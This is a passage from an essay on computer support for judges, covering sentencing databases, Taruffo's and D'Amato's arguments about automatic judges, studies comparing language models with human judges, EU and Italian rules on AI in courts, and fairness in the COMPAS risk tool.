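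The people who neglected ASSYST were mostly probation officers rather than judges, and the program did not threaten anyone's discretion, since the guidelines had already removed much of that discretion. The example therefore supports Leith's general point about users better than it supports any claim about judicial pride. Still, if officers would not use a program that saved them tedious calculations, designers had little reason to expect that judges would welcome one that advised them on punishment.

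Leith's other legal example is CASE, David Bainbridge's program for magistrates, who deal with less serious crimes in England and Wales. It checked whether a proposed sentence was lawful and then showed how often courts had imposed each kind of penalty. Its statistics covered only theft and burglary and came from 600 cases in four courts. Bainbridge believed that CASE would free magistrates to concentrate on matters within their discretion, but it never got beyond demonstrations. According to Leith, CASE solved a problem that magistrates did not have, because research had already shown that technical law was not the difficult part of their work.

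Leith had openly opposed legal expert systems since the 1980s, and he gives no systematic count of which programs people used. Still, Schild later came to a similar conclusion about his own subject, sentencing. In *Comparing sentencing decision support systems for judges and lawyers*, Schild and Zeleznikow accept that sentencing has not been a fruitful area for research on decision support, although business and engineering use such systems widely. They argue that this is because sentencing is concerned mainly with consistency of process and less with consistency of outcome. On this view, a judge who has considered the right things in the right way has been consistent, even if a colleague would have given a shorter sentence. A chart of other judges' sentences compares outcomes, which are not the judge's main concern.

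### Canada, New South Wales and Scotland

The sentencing databases gave judges no advice, not even on whether a new sentence should be above or below the average of the old ones. They were therefore a milder test of judges' attitudes than an expert system would have been. The results were still mixed, as Tata and colleagues show in their survey of the field.

In Canada, Anthony Doob and Norman Park ran a decision support system for sentencing for six years in four provinces. By 1990 only Saskatchewan still had it, and in its last stages it contained only Court of Appeal decisions. Doob gave two reasons why judges had made so little use of it. First, they were not interested in what other trial judges were currently doing, because their legal tradition gave this no weight and they were not used to seeing it presented as numbers. Second, what authority there was in sentencing came from the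 Court of Appeal, and the database had none.

The separate system in British Columbia, which Berman and Hafner had admired in 1989, closed in 1992. Its IT director blamed high costs, especially for data collection and a powerful mainframe. He also said that the designers had not consulted judges enough at the start, so judges found the information unhelpful. Schild's complaint about too few characteristics fits this account, but a better classification would not have addressed the costs or Doob's point about authority.

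The New South Wales system did better than its Canadian predecessors and outlasted them. Development began in 1988, and the database included sentencing law and appeal judgments as well as statistics. The state's Judicial Commission, which the Chief Justice chairs, runs the system and is also responsible for training judges. The Commission reported that log-ins grew steadily, but nobody had evaluated the system independently by 1996, and nobody can tell from a log-in whether the judge changed a sentence. By 2000 the database held about 170,000 cases from local courts and 20,000 from higher courts, yet the state's appeal court remained lukewarm about the use of its statistics. Potas (2004), in *Use and Limitations of Sentencing Statistics*, describes the system as part of a larger collection of legal and statistical information that the Commission still maintained on its internal network.

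Scotland copied the Australian example after its second most senior judge, the Lord Justice-Clerk, saw the New South Wales system at a conference and asked the University of Strathclyde to study whether the High Court could have a similar one. The study ran from June 1993 to January 1995. In November 1995 the courts administration began funding a first phase with up to 13 judges, and the pilot later included 18.

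The Scottish judges had asked for the system themselves, so its designers avoided the mistake made in British Columbia. But Scotland had no equivalent of the Judicial Commission, and the designers thought that without a public body to defend it, the system might lose its funding or fail to adapt when judges asked for new information. Tata and colleagues thought adaptability might explain why the New South Wales system had lasted.

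### Neither endorsement nor rejection

Tata later described judges as neither endorsing nor rejecting these systems. The history of the databases suggests why they did neither.

Full endorsement would be risky for a judge who values discretion. Once a court treats the usual range of sentences as a standard, lawyers can cite it against any judge who departs from it, and a description of past practice becomes close to a rule. Tata and colleagues noted in 1996 that judges had no formal duty to consult the Scottish system but might feel some informal pressure to do so, and that in a familiar type of case they might want good reasons before going outside the usual limits.

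Rejecting decision support also carries a risk for judges, because the public remains concerned about unequal sentences. In the United States, others responded to that concern with federal guidelines that greatly reduced judges' discretion, and many judges disliked the result. A voluntary database that judges control lets them respond to the concern without giving up any power. It is therefore rational for them to support such a system in public and consult it only when they choose.

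This explanation makes judges' reluctance look less like a dislike of computers, and recent events also suggest this. In 2025, two US federal judges withdrew orders because an intern and a law clerk had used AI. Neither had needed a court to buy a system and persuade them to try it, which fits Leith's view that people adopt tools that help them with work they already want to do. His judgment of the technology has held up less well. In 2010 he listed natural language processing, the attempt to make computers handle ordinary language, among the fields that had received heavy government funding in the 1980s without becoming central to computing. Large language models have since made it central.

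However, both of these court employees used AI for research and drafting, and the judges they worked for still had to decide the case. A judge may welcome help with a first draft but not want software to recommend how long someone should spend in prison.

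## Whether a computer could or should decide cases

Michele Taruffo's chapter deals directly with what a computer could take over from a judge. Taruffo was an Italian specialist in court procedure, and according to Giabardo (2023), this was his only article expressly about AI in the courts. Giabardo's *Ancora su “Il giudice e l’algoritmo”* quotes the chapter and considers how it bears on today's technology.

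### What Taruffo thought logic could capture

In Giabardo's account, Taruffo starts by describing a judicial decision as a set of choices among possible decisions. If a driver has crashed on a wet road at night, the judge chooses which account of the speed to believe, which legal duty applies, and what "reasonable care" requires in the rain. The reasoning has the structure of a dialogue, because the judge has to consider the arguments for and against each possibility. The judge must then justify the result, and something like a bad mood might explain a decision but could never justify it. Finally, real decisions are complex, variable, flexible and full of discretion. Taruffo therefore wrote that any attempt to interpret them through logical rules "may appear as doomed to failure".

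These premises rule out the old picture of a judgment as a syllogism, in which a rule and a fact lead to a single answer. But they are compatible with formal models of a dispute such as Prakken and Sartor's, which Taruffo welcomed. Giabardo describes Taruffo as sceptical about the logic of his day and cautiously optimistic about what would follow it. Leith, in the same volume, was more pessimistic.

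Even a good model of argument can only test whether a conclusion follows from given facts and readings of the law. The judge still has to choose which facts and readings to accept, as in the dispute over the secret recipe.

One of the two practical uses Taruffo discussed was for simple, frequent and repetitive matters, where someone would "only insert the individual data" and the computer would produce the order or decree. He was mildly sceptical about this too, but did not rule it out. Such a program would be an automatic judge for small matters, so Taruffo, a contributor to the volume, was willing to consider a modest version of what its editors dismissed. Public authorities have since adopted something similar for simpler decisions. Giabardo mentions Oracle Policy Automation, a rule-based system that Australia's immigration department has used in granting visas.

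The other use was decision support, particularly in sentencing. Taruffo liked the aim of making discretion more rational, but warned of "eliminating the judge's discretion rather than rationalizing it". He added that even this might be reasonable if one assumes that uniformity should replace case-by-case evaluation. Whether it should is a question about justice, and the answer does not depend on how good the computer is.

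Giabardo answers the question more firmly than Taruffo did. In 1908 the American scholar Roscoe Pound attacked "mechanical jurisprudence", the idea of law as the blind application of rules, and Giabardo sees the automatic judge as its latest form. He thinks the law is not a machine and should not become one, because empathy, intuition and even emotion help a judge understand what a conflict means to the people in it. Taruffo might not have gone so far, since in a 2018 review he criticised a book on emotions in the courtroom for neglecting the rational side of judges' reasons.

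### D'Amato's imaginary computer

Two decades before the volume, the American law professor D'Amato (1977) wrote *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?*. He assumes that legal theorists have found a method that gives a definite answer to every legal question, and that a computer can apply it without discretion. He then asks what society would gain and lose by letting the computer decide cases.

D'Amato's computer works by statistics. A team of lawyers reads a state's reported cases and records perhaps fifty relevant facts for each, along with the winner, coded +1 for the plaintiff and −1 for the defendant. A multiple regression, which estimates how strongly each fact is associated with each result, then produces a score for any new set of facts. A score of −0.77 means that the defendant wins with strong support in the law, while a score of 0.0037 means that the plaintiff barely wins. D'Amato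 suggests that a higher court could review every score between −0.05 and 0.05. Human judges would therefore review the second case, and the team would add their decision to the data.

A jury would still decide what had happened. Lawyers could enter the facts they hoped to prove, see the score, and drop a hopeless case before trial. D'Amato expected the computer to have most of its effect at this stage, when lawyers would use it as "a glorified set of law books" that gives definite answers.

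D'Amato preferred to start with preliminary questions such as choice of law, that is, which state's law applies when a dispute involves more than one. Litigants spend a great deal on these questions, often because the side with the weaker case hopes to exhaust the other. D'Amato thought the ordinary person would rather have a cheap and prompt answer here than a perfect one. He thought criminal cases would be the worst place to begin, partly because an American jury can acquit a defendant in defiance of the law and a computer could not.

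D'Amato's argument from cost was also a reply to Joseph Weizenbaum, who had been appalled when psychiatrists wanted to treat patients with his conversation program, DOCTOR. D'Amato objected that most people cannot afford a therapist, so their alternative to the computer is no therapy. He admitted that the comparison with courts is imperfect, because litigants do not pay the judge. It fits private arbitration better, because the parties usually pay the arbitrator. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that the American Arbitration Association has developed an AI-driven platform meant to provide faster and much cheaper decisions.

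The main loss would be that the law would stop developing, since each new decision would only reflect the old ones. D'Amato was content to leave reform to legislatures and the highest court. He also could not reduce some questions to a list of facts, such as whether a court should refuse to apply another state's law because it offends local public policy. He proposed a second score for public policy, which a human court could disregard. On this point, his thought experiment about replacing judges led him to a "combination computer-judge system".

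D'Amato's claim that a computer will have no bias unless someone programs it in is the weakest part of the article. He warns that the regression might find a link between the number of letters in people's names and their success in court, and he relies on the lawyers to remove such irrelevant facts. But if past judges favored wealthy litigants, even a relevant fact, such as a party's place of business, could carry that preference into the new scores without anyone programming it in.

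### Language models in the judge's seat

Researchers can now test a computer in the judge's role. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) repeated with OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had carried out with 31 US federal judges. The experiment simulated an appeal based on a real war crimes case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Its four versions varied whether the defendant was portrayed sympathetically or unsympathetically and whether the lower court had followed precedent or departed from it. If a judge decides purely by law, the precedent should affect the decision but the defendant's portrayal should not.

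GPT-4o showed almost exactly that pattern. Precedent strongly affected its decisions, and sympathy did not. Law students in the earlier research had behaved much the same way, but the defendant's character had influenced the federal judges, and precedent had bound them less.

On this narrow task, a computer followed the law more accurately than professional judges, but Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, do not conclude that it was the better judge. The students also followed the law closely, and most people would agree that they were not qualified to sit as judges. Experienced judges may know when strictly applying precedent would be unjust, or they may have bad habits that students have not yet acquired. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, because it measures what influenced the decision, not whether the decision was just. It is also small, with about eight judges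 for each version of one case, and the participants did not hear witnesses or have to establish the facts.

The researchers also tried to make GPT-4o behave more like a human judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and they told it to consider sympathy. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. Posner and Saran (2025) take this to suggest that the tendency is deeply embedded in the model's architecture. Their interpretation appears in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that the AI model Claude wrote and they lightly edited.

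That goes further than the evidence. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, found that similar prompts did make language models somewhat less rigid, although still far more rigid than people. Their much larger study compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to decide by justice. The human participants balanced the two.

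This result is more troubling for an automatic judge than a simple preference for rules would be. Whoever writes the instruction decides in advance whether law or justice will prevail in every case, whereas a human judge can weigh them case by case. Katz and Zamir also found that the models' decisions varied much less than people's. They generally consider consistency a virtue, but a mistaken model could affect cases in every courtroom rather than just one judge's.

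Another experiment concerned the field that D'Amato had chosen in 1977. The participants acted as judges and decided which state's law governed a claim over a car accident. An earlier version with federal judges had compared a strict rule, which applies the law of the place of the accident, with the modern American standard, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The researchers reported on the website Conflict of Laws that the rule may constrain judges more than the standard does, but that judges were less predictable than expected even under seemingly clear rules. Eric Posner described the AI results in a lecture in April 2026. According to the University of Chicago Law School, the human judges had been inconsistent and had made occasional factual or legal errors, while the AI models applied the rules completely consistently and made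 no mistakes.

D'Amato had predicted this. The score needs careful interpretation, however, because the researchers counted every departure from the law as an error. Under a flexible standard, a judge who reaches an unusual result may be using the discretion the standard allows.

AI has also overcome the technical obstacles of 1998. A language model can read a case without anyone coding it by hand or writing down everyday knowledge as rules. Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first on October 1, 2026, with 88.56 percent on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks. Toohey's *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* (2026) describes a study in which sixteen law professors answered 40 questions on contract law and then compared answers without knowing who had written them. They preferred the AI's answer in 75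 percent of nearly 3,000 comparisons. According to Scottish Legal News' *Invitation to cheat*, they also marked the AI's answers as potentially misleading or harmful far less often than their colleagues' answers.

Computers can now make judgments even about "reasonable care", one of Sartor's examples of a concept too closely tied to human life to formalize. Researchers at Duke University compared chatbots' judgments of what is reasonable with people's. The chatbots did well in some areas but showed worrying tendencies in others, according to Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What’s “Reasonable”?* (2026).

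Posner still doubts that AI will replace judges. One of his reasons is that a language model can give plausible legal arguments that may not be what produced its answer, which recalls Taruffo's distinction between explaining and justifying. Yet Posner also holds that human judges' published reasons, which he calls the "official story", often differ from their real ones. If courts accept a human judgment because its stated reasons are good, whatever went on in the judge's mind, they would need another reason to reject an equally well-reasoned judgment from a machine. His other main reason is that judges belong to a complicated structure of courts that answer to one another and respond to political and social pressure. That would make judges difficult to replace, but it does not show that a computer could not decide a case.

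### Support and replacement in European law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 makes a distinction very close to the editors'. It classifies certain systems as high-risk if courts use them to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a particular case, and it treats similar systems for out-of-court dispute resolution the same way. Suppliers must manage the systems' risks, document how they work and design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers have postponed them to December 2, 2027.

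According to the Act's preamble, AI may support judges' decision-making power but should not replace it, and the final decision must remain human-driven. A preamble guides the interpretation of an EU law but creates no duties of its own, so this sentence is weaker than a ban on automatic judges.

Italy has a firmer rule. Under Article 15 of Law 132 of 2025, in force since October 10, 2025, only judges may decide how to interpret and apply the law, how to assess facts and evidence, and how to rule. Taruffo listed nearly the same choices in 1998. The law still allows AI to help organise the courts and simplify judicial work.

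Both laws are consistent with the editors' view that a human should decide. But Sartor and Branting treated supporting judges as the safe alternative to replacing them, while the EU's AI Act classifies many kinds of support as high-risk. The Act makes exceptions for narrow procedural and preparatory tasks, which might cover a program that assembles a routine order but probably not one that advises on how the law applies to a defendant.

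### The trouble with partly automated judging

Morison and Harkens (2019) explain why computer support for judges may deserve caution. They doubt that even a more powerful computer could fully reproduce judging, because they see law as a social activity in which people argue over which methods and standards are appropriate, and better calculation does not settle that argument. They also warn that having a human judge at the end of the process does not remove the dangers of automation, since many of the problems remain once an algorithm's framing of a case has influenced the judge's thinking.

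Suppose a program labels a defendant seeking bail "high risk". If the judge releases him and he commits a crime, people will ask why the judge ignored the warning. If the judge keeps him in jail, nobody will learn whether he would have stayed out of trouble. The judge is free to disagree with the program, but only the decision to release can visibly go wrong. Giabardo expects many judges to protect themselves by following the computer even when its answer seems unjust. He compares them to an airline pilot who lets the autopilot fly the plane and steps in only in exceptional circumstances. That is sensible for a pilot, but Giabardo thinks a judge who merely accepts a calculated result is no longer judging.

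The editors could reply that judges have never worked without influences. Sentencing guidelines, law clerks and senior colleagues all affect how a judge sees a case before deciding it, but nobody concludes that they are the real judges. A named judge still has to give reasons, and the losing side can appeal. This reply is stronger for tools that widen what a judge sees, such as a search that finds precedents on both sides, than for a tool that gives a single recommendation. The low use of the sentencing databases suggests that judges can ignore a computer they do not find useful, but an aid that saves them hours of work will be harder to ignore.

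It also helps if judges disclose the aid. The University of Chicago Law School describes a federal appeals judge who asked an AI model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. The judge found the answer helpful, although it did not decide the case, and disclosed it in the opinion. The parties could then criticise this step like any other. Posner wants a human to decide even when the law supports both sides equally, so that people can argue about the choice.

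### How Sartor's argument changed

Sartor still opposes the automatic judge, but now for different reasons. In 2022 he and Amedeo Santosuosso wrote about systems that learn from past judgments to predict new ones. In the passages that Giabardo quotes, they point out that such a system predicts what judges will probably do, which may not be legally correct. Its predictions are therefore more useful to a party deciding whether to sue than to a judge, whose task is to decide correctly. Sartor also helped develop CLAUDETTE, a tool for parties that detects unfair terms in online consumer contracts.

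Santosuosso and Sartor also argue that machines decide nothing, because deciding requires authority and nobody has given them any. Machines can replace humans only if humans let them, either by giving predictions legal force or by passively following them. In 1998 the editors had stressed how hard it is to reproduce what judges do. Improvements in AI could weaken that argument but not the one about authority, since even a computer that never made a legal mistake would still need someone to authorize it to decide. The argument about authority also accounts for the problem of partly automated judging, because a judge who always follows the prediction has in practice given the machine that authority. Giabardo finds the argument reassuring in principle but thinks the risk of passive acceptance is high.

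Sartor applied a similar idea to COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In a 2022 article, he, Francesca Lagioia and Riccardo Rovatti examined the complaint that the program treats racial groups unequally. They showed that a system can be equally accurate for two groups and still produce different results, because the groups reoffend at different rates.

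In a hypothetical example, a program assesses two groups of 100 defendants. In the first group, 60 will reoffend, and in the second, 30 will. In each group, the program labels 80 percent of future reoffenders "high risk" and wrongly gives the same label to 20 percent of the others. It classifies 80 people correctly in each group, but it labels 56 people "high risk" in the first (48 correctly and 8 wrongly) and only 38 in the second (24 correctly and 14 wrongly).

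Requiring a higher score for the label in the first group could make the two totals equal, but it would apply different standards to different people. Lagioia, Rovatti and Sartor regard this as a political choice about values and want to leave it to competent human decision-makers under proper scrutiny. Much of that choice comes before any judge sees a defendant, when someone decides which score counts as "high risk", so reserving the final decision to the judge does not by itself let a judge make that earlier choice.
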